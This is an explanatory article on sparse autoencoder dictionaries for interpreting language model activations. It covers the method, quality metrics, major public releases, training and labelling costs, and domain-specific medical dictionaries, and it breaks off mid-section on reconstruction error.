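# Task-specific dictionaries and shared general-purpose dictionary releases in language model interpretability

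## Dictionaries of model activations and the two ways to obtain one

A dictionary is a learned set of directions whose sparse weighted sums approximate a language model's internal activations at one place in the network. Researchers use dictionaries to turn these activations, which are long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly, into short lists of items that a person can often name. A research team can train its own dictionary on text from the domain it cares about, or download one that another group trained on broad text. Large published collections include Gemma Scope for Google's Gemma models and Llama Scope for Meta's Llama 3.1.

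### Activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. The numbers in these vectors are the activations. Each layer contains an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Both sublayers add their output to a running vector, the residual stream, which is the input to later layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one of Google's smaller models, the residual stream has 2,304 entries per token.

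Reading such a vector one entry, or one neuron, at a time works for some neurons but fails for many, because a neuron is often polysemantic, meaning that it activates on several unrelated kinds of text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) builds on an existing hypothesis about the cause, called superposition. A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, but a model can represent more concepts than that if each concept gets its own direction and the directions overlap a little. The overlap causes interference, which does little harm as long as few concepts are present on any one token. If the hypothesis is right, the activations contain the concepts, each spread over many neurons, and the task is to find their directions.

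Cunningham and colleagues searched for these directions in two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. One learned unit activated almost only on apostrophes, and removing it lowered the model's prediction of the "s" that follows an apostrophe in a possessive or contraction more than any other prediction. The single residual-stream entry that best represented apostrophes carried different information at different activation strengths. To test many units, they had a language model write a description of each one and then predict from the description where the unit would activate. On average, the learned directions scored well above neurons and above the directions that standard statistical methods produce, though the advantage shrank with depth and nearly vanished in the final layer. For the first five units in one layer, the correlation between predicted and actual activations ranged from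 −0.11 to 0.57, and a unit with the plausible description "legal terms and court case references" scored only 0.19.

### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation

The usual tool for learning a dictionary is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network with one hidden layer. A team runs text through the language model, collects the activations at one site, and trains the SAE to output the same vector that it receives, under pressure to use few hidden units at a time. For an activation $x$ with $n$ entries, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write the encoder and the decoder as

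$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $f(x)$ is a list of $M$ nonnegative activation values, most of them zero, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The function $\sigma$ sets small or negative values to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction $d_i$ of the dictionary, so in the second equation the reconstruction is $b_{\text{dec}}$ plus the weighted sum $f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots$ over the few values that are not zero. $M$ is normally much larger than $n$.

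Lieberum and colleagues call each learned unit a latent, to distinguish it from the concept it may or may not capture. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both, which can be confusing. A latent can match a concept closely, cover only part of one, combine two, or correspond to nothing a person would recognise.

Training minimises a loss with two parts, reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty:

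$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents. Designs differ in the penalty $S$. Cunningham and colleagues used the L1 norm, which is the sum of the latents' values. Lieberum and colleagues penalised the number of active latents and used an activation function, JumpReLU, that sets a latent's value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent. A third design, TopK, keeps only the $k$ largest values, so it doesn't need a sparsity penalty.

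A toy case shows the trade. Suppose that activations have three entries and the dictionary has four latents, with directions A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0), C = (0, 0, 1) and D = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Suppose further that D activates on French text and C on numerals, and that $b_{\text{dec}}$ is zero. The activation to rebuild is $x$ = (2.5, 3.1, 1.1). The encoder outputs 4 for D, 1 for C and zero for the other two, so the decoder computes

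$$\hat{x} = 4 \times (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0) + 1 \times (0,\ 0,\ 1) = (2.4,\ 3.2,\ 1.0)$$

Each entry is off by 0.1, which gives a squared error of 0.03. With a penalty of 0.1 per active latent, the loss is 0.03 + 0.2 = 0.23. Latents A, B and C could have rebuilt $x$ perfectly, with values 2.5, 3.1 and 1.1, but with three active latents the loss would be 0.3. Training therefore favours the slightly wrong two-latent answer, and a researcher who inspects the token sees "French" and "numeral" instead of three numbers. The L1 penalty also favours the two-latent answer here (0.53 against 0.67). The loss has no term for whether a latent makes sense to a person, so any interpretability is a by-product of sparsity.

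### Width, L0, variance explained and loss recovered

Width is the number of latents in a dictionary, four in the toy case. Real widths run from about 16,000 to about a million, so even the narrowest dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has seven times as many latents as the residual stream has entries. Besides adding new concepts, a larger dictionary often splits a broad latent from a smaller one into several finer latents, which researchers call feature splitting.

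L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. The toy reconstruction used two, while published dictionaries typically use between 10 and 150. A low L0 gives a shorter and more readable description of each token but usually a worse reconstruction, so the large releases offer several sparsity levels at the same site.

Variance explained is the share of the variance in activations that the reconstruction reproduces. One divides the average squared error by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean, and subtracts the result from one:

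$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

The toy reconstruction would score 99.8% on its one activation if the mean were zero. The measure can be misleading when one direction carries nearly all the variance. In many models, a few activation entries take enormous values on a few tokens, often the first token of a text, and an SAE that rebuilds this one direction well scores high however poorly it rebuilds the others. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. If the dominant direction holds a share $w$ of the variance (about 0.999 in that model) and the SAE rebuilds it almost exactly, the unexplained share of everything else is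 the reported unexplained share divided by $1 - w$.

Loss recovered tests the reconstruction by its effect on the language model. A researcher replaces the activations with their reconstructions in the middle of the model's computation, lets the later layers run, and measures the loss, meaning the model's average error in predicting the next token. The scale runs from ablation, where the researcher wipes the activations out (0%), to the untouched model (100%):

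$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

With an original loss of 2.0, an ablated loss of 10.0 and a loss of 2.4 under the reconstruction, the result is 95%. The percentage depends heavily on how much ablation raises the loss. At a site where ablation raises it only to 2.8, the same reconstruction loss of 2.4 gives 50%. Lieberum and colleagues instead report the increase in loss without scaling it, and found it consistently larger for residual-stream dictionaries than for those on attention or MLP outputs. They attribute this to the residual stream being the bottleneck through which all earlier layers reach the later ones, so a small error there does more harm than a large error in one sublayer's contribution.

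One of the two kinds of measure can also improve while the other barely changes. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, at target L0 values of 80 and 160. Raising the target from 80 to 160 barely changed variance explained but generally improved the language model's performance when reconstructions replaced its activations. Neither kind of measure establishes that the latents are the right ones. Lieberum and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the field had no agreed measure of a dictionary's quality, and Google's team repeated the warning a year later in its report on the successor release.

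### The main general releases

A general release is a set of dictionaries trained on broad text and published for anyone to reuse. Each dictionary belongs to one layer and one site of one model. Gemma Scope was the first large open suite, with more than 400 dictionaries in its main release and over 2,000 counting the versions at different sparsity levels. The stated reason for releasing it was that most groups outside industry cannot afford to train such a suite. Llama Scope followed the same year with 256 dictionaries, one for every combination of 32 layers, four sites and two widths. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to the next generation of Gemma models, and *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers Alibaba's Qwen models.

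| Release | Models | Layers | Sites | Widths | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B; a few for the instruction-tuned 9B | All for 2B and 9B; three for 27B and for the instruction-tuned 9B | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output; residual stream only for 27B and the instruction-tuned 9B | 16K to 1M | Same distribution as the pretraining text of Gemma 1 |
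| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | All | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output, transcoders | 32K and 128K | SlimPajama, a public pretraining corpus |
| Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, each in base and instruction-tuned form | All | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output, transcoders | 16K and 256K at every layer; up to 1M at four layers | Same distribution as the pretraining text of Gemma 3; chat data for the instruction-tuned models |
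| Qwen-Scope (May 2026) | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B and 30B-A3B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B, 27B and 35B-A3B | All | Residual stream | 32K to 128K | In-house pretraining data |

A transcoder, which appears in two of the rows, is similar to an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from its input. This helps researchers trace how one latent influences another. Gemma Scope also includes one suite of transcoders, for the 2B model. Gemma Scope 2 adds dictionaries that span several layers at once. Unusually, it also includes copies trained from different random seeds, for one combination of width and L0 at selected layers, so that users can see how much the latents depend on chance. McDougall and colleagues made the chat versions by finetuning the base-model dictionaries on replies that the Gemma models had generated to real users' prompts. The technical report is dated September, and the public announcement, Google DeepMind's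 *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), came out on 19 December.

The reconstruction scores of these releases are not directly comparable. When Delisle and Tan recomputed them, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was 1.02 to 1.05 times the overall unexplained share in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, and typically 2.1 times in Gemma Scope 2. For Qwen-Scope the typical ratio was 98.8, but the Qwen Team had discarded activations of extreme size before training. The team did not publish its cutoff, so Delisle and Tan tried three, and with each the ratio fell to about 1.03 at the layers they tested. Comparing two releases on variance explained requires knowing which tokens each group left out and how it normalised the rest.

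Newer releases include Decode Research's May 2026 set for Gemma 4, which has residual-stream dictionaries of width 65K and is listed on Neuronpedia (2026), a website for browsing latents. In June 2026 He and colleagues described a suite of dictionaries trained on educational web text for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, and promised the weights "in the coming months". It would complement Qwen-Scope, whose dictionaries come from base models in all cases but one. The interpretability company Goodfire has published smaller releases, which cover a single layer each of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B.

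### Narrow dictionaries and the choice between the two

A narrow dictionary is one that a team trains from scratch on text from a single domain or for a single task, such as medical notes or program code. The equations and the loss are the same as before, but the latents only have to account for the variation in activations on that text, so a dictionary trained only on code doesn't need latents for French or recipes. One example is *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, which an individual uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The suite is narrow only in its training text, and has a dictionary of width 40,960 for each of the model's 64 layers. Each dictionary was trained on 110 million tokens of code, compared with at least 4 billion tokens of general text for those in Gemma Scope. The uploader wanted latents specifically for training a small draft model, and scored every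 latent for how specific it was to code. None of the four releases in the table covers Qwen3.8-27B, which is a fairly common reason to train one's own dictionary.

Where a general release exists for the model, a research team can use the released dictionary as it stands, train a narrow one, or adapt the released dictionary by finetuning it on domain data or adding latents to it. The best option depends on the use. In an audit, which examines a model for hidden, harmful or unintended behaviour, the dictionary must contain a latent that responds to the behaviour, and the auditors may not know in advance what the behaviour is. Comparing studies requires a shared reference, which a release provides because two groups that cite the same latent number in it mean the same direction. Llama Scope was released partly for this purpose, in the hope that open dictionaries would become a common language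 for the field. Anyone can also check an experiment that used a released dictionary by loading the dictionary and rerunning the experiment on the same latents. For a narrow dictionary, a second group needs the original weights, and if the first group never published them, it has to train a new dictionary and see whether the same latents reappear.

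## What it costs to train, store and label a dictionary

A team that trains a dictionary has to run the language model to collect activations, train the SAE on them, store the activations and weights, repeat the training at several sparsity levels and perhaps several seeds, and then work out what the latents respond to. This takes few resources for one small dictionary, but the total grows quickly because every layer and site normally needs its own. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical interpretability methods, names this as a major barrier to wider use of SAEs.

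### A formula for each part

Researchers measure compute in FLOPs (floating-point operations), where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Suppose that the language model has $N$ parameters and the training text $D$ tokens, and, as before, that an activation has $n$ entries and the dictionary $M$ latents. Running the model forward over the text takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter and token:

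$$C_{\text{LM}} = 2ND$$

The SAE's encoder and decoder matrices have $nM$ entries each. Training takes about six operations per weight and token, two to compute the reconstruction and four to work out how each weight should change:

$$C_{\text{SAE}} = 6 \times 2nM \times D = 12\,nMD$$

An efficient implementation can save up to a sixth of this, because it needs no gradients for the language model. Storage depends on the number of bytes $b$ per number, which is 4 at 32-bit precision and 2 at 16-bit. The activations of one site and the weights of one dictionary take up

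$$S_{\text{act}} = b\,nD \qquad S_{\text{weights}} = 2b\,nM$$

With $s$ combinations of layer and site, $k$ sparsity levels and $r$ seeds, a team trains $skr$ dictionaries, and SAE training and weight storage grow by that factor. The language model's share need not grow, because one forward pass produces the activations of every layer and site at once. If the team runs the model over the text $p$ times, the compute for one task is

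$$C_{\text{task}} = 2ND\,p + 12\,nMD \times skr$$

Here $p$ is 1 if all the dictionaries share one pass, and $skr$ if each training run makes its own.

For labelling, a team usually has a language model describe each latent and then test the description, as Cunningham and colleagues did. With a price $e$ per description and $t$ per test, labelling costs

$$C_{\text{label}} = M\,(e + t)$$

### One small dictionary for Gemma 2 2B

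One example is a dictionary with 16,384 latents, trained on 49 million tokens for one site of Gemma 2 2B. Despite its name, the model has 2.6 billion parameters, and its activations have 2,304 entries.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 × 2,304 × 16,384 | 75.5 million |
| File size at 32-bit precision | 4 bytes × 75.5 million | 302 MB |
| SAE training | 6 × 75.5 million × 49 million | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs |
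| Language model, one pass | 2 × 2.6 billion × 49 million | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs |
| Activations, if stored at 32-bit precision | 4 bytes × 2,304 × 49 million | 452 GB |

The biases and thresholds add less than 0.1% to the weights. A GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second would finish in about 46 minutes, which would cost roughly $1.50 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour.

Running the language model takes 11.5 times as much compute as training the SAE. Both amounts are proportional to the number of tokens, so the ratio is the same for any amount of text. The ratio falls as the SAE gets wider and would reach 1 at about 188,000 latents. A team that only needs activations from a middle layer can stop the forward pass there, which roughly halves the language model's compute.

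*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares token budgets from 5 million to 500 million and finds that small budgets can preserve a dictionary's functional behaviour but do not guarantee that the same latents reappear.

### What the large releases cost

Lieberum and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope dictionaries on far more text: 4 billion tokens each at the smallest width, 8 billion at the widths in between, and 16 billion at the largest. The release took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so at six operations per parameter per token, 20% is about 6.3 × 10²² FLOPs. That is enough to train about 230,000 copies of the small dictionary above. In the public announcement, Lieberum and colleagues instead gave a figure of about 15% of the training compute of Gemma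 2 9B. Assuming that model was trained on 8 trillion tokens, this is almost the same amount (6.5 × 10²² FLOPs).

The formula for SAE training can be checked against these statements. It gives about 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs for one sparsity level when summed over the widths, sites and token counts that Lieberum and colleagues list, and 5.9 × 10²² for five levels. The release has 2,000 dictionaries at some 400 combinations of site and width, which implies roughly five levels for each. The forward passes of the Gemma models add less than 2%. Nearly all the compute for a release therefore goes into the SAEs, because many wide dictionaries share the same activations, whereas the forward passes take most of the compute for a single small dictionary.

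Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 PiB of activations to disk so that training jobs could share them (a pebibyte is about 1,126 terabytes). The activations for 8 billion tokens at one site of Gemma 2 9B fill about 100 TiB at 32-bit precision. They estimate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. Training a single dictionary on Gemma 2 9B without waiting for data requires reading more than 1 GiB per second from disk, so they built servers that let several training jobs share the same data. They report that training a dictionary of width 131,000 on a batch of 4,096 activations takes 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that rate, 8 billion tokens take about a day.

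Few academic groups have such disks. A token of text takes 2 bytes, but its activation at one site of Llama 3.1 8B takes 8 kilobytes, about 4,000 times as much. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) avoided storing activations on disk by generating them as needed. Their program fills a buffer with activations, trains on them in random order until half the buffer is used up, then refills and reshuffles it. This way, a single Nvidia A100 GPU is enough to train a dictionary for the 8B model. They estimate that saving the activations first would take about 2 TB of storage and a read speed of at least 500 MB per second. The drawback of their method is that training two dictionaries of different widths at the same site requires generating the activations twice.

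He, Shu and colleagues disclose neither the number of training tokens nor the total compute. Based on the published widths, their 256 dictionaries have about 172 billion weights in total, so each billion training tokens would have required about 10²¹ FLOPs, excluding the computation of running the language model. Google DeepMind's technical report on Gemma Scope 2 gives the batch size and learning rate but no token counts, total compute or storage. The training description in *Qwen-Scope* also omits all three. By the same calculation, its 544 dictionaries have about 253 billion weights, which take up half a terabyte at 16-bit precision. A comparison of the resources used therefore has to rely on Gemma Scope.

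### A hundred tasks against one release

Suppose researchers want small narrow dictionaries for 100 tasks at every site in Gemma 2 2B. The model has 26 layers with three sites each, or 78 sites. Five sparsity levels and three seeds per level at each site make 1,170 dictionaries per task and 117,000 in total. For simplicity, this estimate treats every site as 2,304 entries wide.

Training the SAEs takes 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, whether or not they share the language model's forward passes. If each training run makes its own forward passes, the language model adds 3.0 × 10²² FLOPs, for a total of 3.2 × 10²², about half the compute used for Gemma Scope. If all the dictionaries for a task share one pass, the language model adds only 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and the total falls by a factor of 12 to 2.6 × 10²¹, or 4% of Gemma Scope's compute.

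Sharing everything means storing about 35 TB of activations per task, which a team can delete before starting the next. A team can avoid this storage by training the 15 dictionaries for one site side by side on the same stream of activations. Together they need about 18 GB of GPU memory, at 16 bytes per weight for the weights, gradients and optimiser state. The language model then runs 78 times per task instead of 1,170, and the total for 100 tasks is 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

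Comparing these totals with the whole of Gemma Scope flatters the narrow dictionaries. The release also covers two larger models, has dictionaries with up to a million latents, and used 80 to 330 times as many tokens for each. The closest equivalent to the hypothetical programme is the part of the release with the same model, sites and width, which at five sparsity levels took about 7.3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Dividing the cost $R$ of a release by the cost of one task gives the number of tasks at which narrow dictionaries have used up as much compute:

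$$T^{*} = \frac{R}{C_{\text{task}}}$$

| Part of Gemma Scope | Compute (FLOPs) | Break-even, 1,170 dictionaries per task, shared pass | Break-even, 1,170 per task, separate passes | Break-even, one dictionary per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, width 16K, all layers and sites | 7.3 × 10²⁰ | 28 tasks | 2 tasks | 2,600 tasks |
| Gemma 2 2B, all widths | 1.5 × 10²² | 560 tasks | 45 tasks | 53,000 tasks |
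| Whole release | 6.3 × 10²² | 2,400 tasks | 190 tasks | 230,000 tasks |

Which approach is cheaper depends on the assumptions, and the break-even point ranges from two tasks to 230,000. The most important assumption is how much of the model each task requires. A researcher who studies one layer needs a few dictionaries and will never spend close to what a release costs, while one who traces a computation through the whole model needs most of the grid. Using one seed instead of three raises the break-even point in the first row from 28 tasks to 82.

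The compute needed for each task is proportional to the token budget. If the narrow dictionaries needed 500 million tokens instead of 49 million, every break-even point in the table would be about ten times lower, and the narrow programme would use more compute than the equivalent part of the release from the third task onward. The case for narrow dictionaries as a way to save compute therefore depends on small token budgets being good enough for the purpose.

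### Labels can cost more than training

The figures so far don't include the cost of labelling. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built the labelling pipeline that much of the field uses. It runs 10 million tokens through the model and the SAE. For each latent, it then gives 40 short texts on which the latent is active to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which writes a description. This costs about $200 per million latents, or $3.28 for the small dictionary.

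Testing the descriptions costs much more than writing them. Paulo and colleagues propose two fairly cheap tests, in which a language model acts as the judge. In detection, the judge reads the description and decides whether a text activates the latent at all. In fuzzing, it decides whether the marked words in a text are the right ones. With 100 texts per latent and Llama 70B as the judge, the two tests together cost about $1,260 per 100,000 latents, 63 times as much as the descriptions. Testing the small dictionary this way costs $207, compared with $1.50 to train it. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, testing it costs about $1,900. The older method of simulation, in which a model predicts the latent's activation on each token, would cost around $36,000 with Claude if it ran token by token.

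Other researchers report widely varying costs. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a cost of about $50 for 540 latents with the same pipeline, including $45 for scoring. At that rate, the small dictionary would cost about $1,500. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), an AI agent proposes and tests a description over four rounds, which costs $0.006 per latent with a small model and up to $0.13 with the most capable ones. The small-model figure is 34 times the cost of a single-prompt description, which is close to the price that Paulo and colleagues give.

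Prices have also come down. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, projects that scoring the descriptions for a 16,384-latent dictionary would cost $30.52 by simulation and $1.22 by detection, using a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text. For dictionaries of that width on all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, simulation would cost $794. However, a score may not measure how good the description is. Chen examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia for 500 latents of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Most of the positive examples had the latent's strongest token in the exact centre of the text, so a rule that answers "yes" whenever the central token is marked scored 0.979 without using the description, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read it. The runs do not record which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the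 marks from the pipeline's code. The language models showed no sign of exploiting this pattern in the few examples that could reveal it, but a high fuzzing score on such data is weak evidence that a label is right.

A team with a narrow task may reduce labelling costs by labelling only the latents that turn out to matter for it. Another option is to label only the latents that reappear when the dictionary is retrained. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules, puts the cost of judging a full dictionary of 2,048 latents at about $420, and at $43 with this filter. The filter requires several trained dictionaries, though training small ones may well be cheaper than labelling every latent. It also yields fewer interpretable latents in total. A third option is to reuse one labeller across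 dictionaries. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) presents a language model finetuned to describe a latent from its direction alone, and it worked on dictionaries outside its training data. The evidence comes mainly from Gemma models and Gemma Scope 2, and the descriptions used to train the labeller were expensive to produce.

### Who pays

The publisher of a release pays for training once, and later users pay only to download it and run the model on their own text. At the GPU price assumed above, Gemma Scope would have cost about $350,000 in compute, excluding storage, staff and failed runs. If 1,000 researchers use it, that is $350 per researcher, which none of them has to pay. Labels can also be shared. Paulo and colleagues published descriptions for several of the Gemma Scope dictionaries for the 9B model, so users of those dictionaries can look up a latent's description without running a labeling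 pipeline.

A task-specific dictionary costs much less than a general-purpose release, but each user has to pay for training and labels again. Two teams working on the same task both pay unless the first publishes its weights. However, each team pays only for the dictionaries it needs, whereas the publisher of a general-purpose release has to train dictionaries for every layer and site without knowing which ones anyone will use.

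The break-even table therefore matters mainly to funders and laboratories deciding whether to produce a release. Gemma Scope has already been paid for, so a researcher choosing today can use it for free, while a narrow dictionary costs a few dollars of compute plus labels. For a single dictionary, that difference is probably too small to matter, and the choice should depend on which dictionary contains the latents the researcher needs. Cost becomes decisive when a project needs dictionaries across a whole model, or when the model has no release.

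### Sharing a dictionary between layers

Apart from finetuning a released dictionary instead of starting from scratch, the main way to save on training is to train fewer dictionaries. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, exploit the fact that neighbouring layers of a language model often have similar activations. They measure the angle between the activations of each pair of layers, merge the most similar layers into groups, and train one SAE per group on activations drawn at random from its layers. If obtaining the activations costs $A$, training one SAE costs $T$, and the model has $L$ layers in $G$ groups, the cost falls from $A + LT$ to $A + GT$. The share saved is

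$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{A + GT}{A + LT}$$

$G$ is the smallest number of groups that keeps the largest angular distance within each group, averaged over the groups, below 0.2. Reconstruction quality drops faster above that threshold.

On three Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, this rule gave 6, 9 and 6 groups and saved 42.5%, 53.3% and 53.7% of the compute. The unexplained share of the variance rose by about 0.015, and the language model's loss under the reconstructions rose by about a further 0.6 percentage points. Descriptions of the latents scored about as well as for ordinary dictionaries. Training a smaller dictionary for every layer also saves compute, but at equal compute the grouped dictionaries did better on all three models, with 0.108 of the variance unexplained against 0.115 on the smallest and 0.182 against 0.188 on the largest.

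Grouping also leaves fewer latents to label, which may save more money than the reduction in compute, given the prices above. However, the compute savings would be smaller for a narrow dictionary on a larger model, because grouping does not reduce $A$. For the small Gemma dictionary, $A$ is 11.5 times $T$, so halving the number of residual-stream dictionaries from 26 to 13 saves about 35%. Ghilardi and colleagues tested only Pythia models, one ratio of latents to activation size, and one type of SAE, so the threshold of 0.2 may not carry over to Gemma or Llama.

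A Group-SAE still reads and rebuilds one layer at a time. Dictionaries that join several layers, such as the crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders in Gemma Scope 2, are a different matter and become more expensive with every layer added. In these designs a latent reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones, or in a transcoder to the outputs of their MLPs. It therefore needs a separate decoder direction for each layer it writes to. If each of $L$ layers has its own $M$ latents, the number of weights is

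$$nM\left(L + \frac{L(L+1)}{2}\right)$$

compared with $2nML$ for separate dictionaries. The squared term soon dominates. Four layers need 1.75 times as many weights as four separate dictionaries, while all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B at a width of 16,384 per layer would need 14.2 billion weights instead of 2.0 billion, about seven times as many.

Google DeepMind reports that a straightforward implementation of a multi-layer dictionary needs compute that grows with the square of the number of layers. Its engineers made the growth roughly linear by computing only with the few active latents, but this does not reduce the number of weights, which they had to split across many devices. They also shortened training by initializing the multi-layer dictionaries from trained single-layer ones. Even so, Gemma Scope 2 has cross-layer transcoders only for its two smallest models, with 270 million and 1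 billion parameters, and its crosscoders cover four layers of each model.

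## What a dictionary learns when it is trained on one domain

A dictionary has a fixed number of latents, and a language model probably represents many more concepts than that. Which concepts get a latent depends on the training loss, which is averaged over the training text. A concept that occurs on one token in ten therefore counts fifty times as much as an equally strong one that occurs on one token in 500. Changing the text changes how much each concept counts, which is the main argument for training on a single domain.

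### Two latents for three concepts

Suppose that a model represents program code, French and medical symptoms as perpendicular directions of strength 1, with at most one of them on any token. The dictionary has two latents, and the penalty is 0.1 per active latent, as in the earlier toy case. A concept of strength $s$ without a latent leaves a squared error of $s^2$ each time it occurs. With a latent, it costs only the penalty $\lambda$. If the concept occurs on a share $p$ of tokens, giving it a latent lowers the average loss by

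$$\text{gain} = p\,(s^2 - \lambda)$$

| Concept | Share of tokens, broad text | Gain | Share of tokens, medical text | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | 10% | 0.090 | 0% | 0 |
| French | 4% | 0.036 | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| Medical symptoms | 0.2% | 0.0018 | 15% | 0.135 |

When the dictionary is trained on broad text, its latents represent code and French, and leaving out symptoms adds only 0.002 to the average error. When it is trained on medical text, its latents represent symptoms and French, and none represent code.

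A latent that points between the French and symptoms directions would leave more error than one that represents French alone. At an angle $\theta$ from the French direction, the average error is $0.04\sin^2\theta + 0.002\cos^2\theta$, which is smallest when $\theta$ is zero.

The gain depends on a concept's strength and its overlap with other concepts, as well as its frequency. With a strength of 5, the symptoms concept would have a gain of about 0.05 on broad text and would displace French. If a rare concept has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with a common one, the common concept's latent already reconstructs 64% of it, so a separate latent gains only $0.36p$ instead of $0.9p$. Rare concepts with a common neighbour are therefore especially likely to go without a latent, and a researcher who inspects those tokens will see the neighbour's label.

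A third latent would solve the problem in the toy case, so widening the dictionary is an alternative to narrowing its training text. In practice, the dictionary may need to be very wide. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but a dictionary of 34 million latents trained on that model had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests how a concept's frequency affects its recovery, using artificial activations built from 3,200 known concepts. When some concepts are more frequent than others, TopK recovers 43% of all the concepts and three other designs recover 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered concepts are among the most frequent, yet reconstruction scores are high. In a simpler setting, BatchTopK also reconstructed well but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 concepts. The experiment supports the capacity argument, but it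 also means that better reconstruction is weak evidence of better latents. Narrowing the text to one domain doesn't remove the problem, since medical text has rare concepts too.

Broad dictionaries do capture some specialised concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* identifies 540 latents, out of about two million for Llama 3.2 1B, that are specific to one of 15 languages. It finds a similar pattern across layers in Gemma Scope, whose training text is mainly English. However, the search kept only latents active on more than 10% of a language's tokens, so these concepts are very common in text in that language. Rarer concepts, such as a rare disease, are harder to capture. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, observe that general dictionaries often miss domain concepts that are uncommon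 in their training text, and they adapt released dictionaries for this reason.

### Medical dictionaries compared with Gemma Scope

The most direct test of the argument is the comparison in *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025). The paper's dataset combines public datasets into about 195,000 medical question-answer examples, or roughly 50 million tokens. About 94% of the examples are multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Most of the rest come from US licensing exams, and a few hundred concern research abstracts. O'Neill and colleagues joined each question, its options, the correct answer and any explanation into one uniformly formatted string.

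They trained JumpReLU dictionaries on the residual stream after layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, for 49 million tokens each, about one pass through the dataset. The 2B dictionaries have widths of 16K and 65K, with a target L0 of 20. The 9B dictionaries have seven widths from 16K to about a million, with target L0 values that rise with width from 20 to about 650. The baseline is Gemma Scope, whose dictionaries were each trained on at least 80 times as many tokens.

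O'Neill and colleagues report that their dictionaries explained 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope on medical text at every L0. These figures could be percentage points or relative increases. If Gemma Scope explained 70%, the medical dictionaries would explain 85 to 90% in the first case and about 80 to 84% in the second. Loss recovered and the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions were also consistently higher.

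### What the remaining error contains

O'Neill and colleagues also examined the part of the activations that the dictionaries fail to reconstruct, using a test from *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024). The idea is that if a dictionary lacks a latent for some direction, the missing component should still be easy to recover from the original activation.

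The test starts by computing the error for each activation, $e = x - \hat{x}$. A linear regression then predicts the squared length of the error from $x$, which shows whether the activation reveals how badly the dictionary will do. A second regression predicts the whole error vector, using a matrix $B$ and a constant $c$:

$$e \approx Bx + c$$

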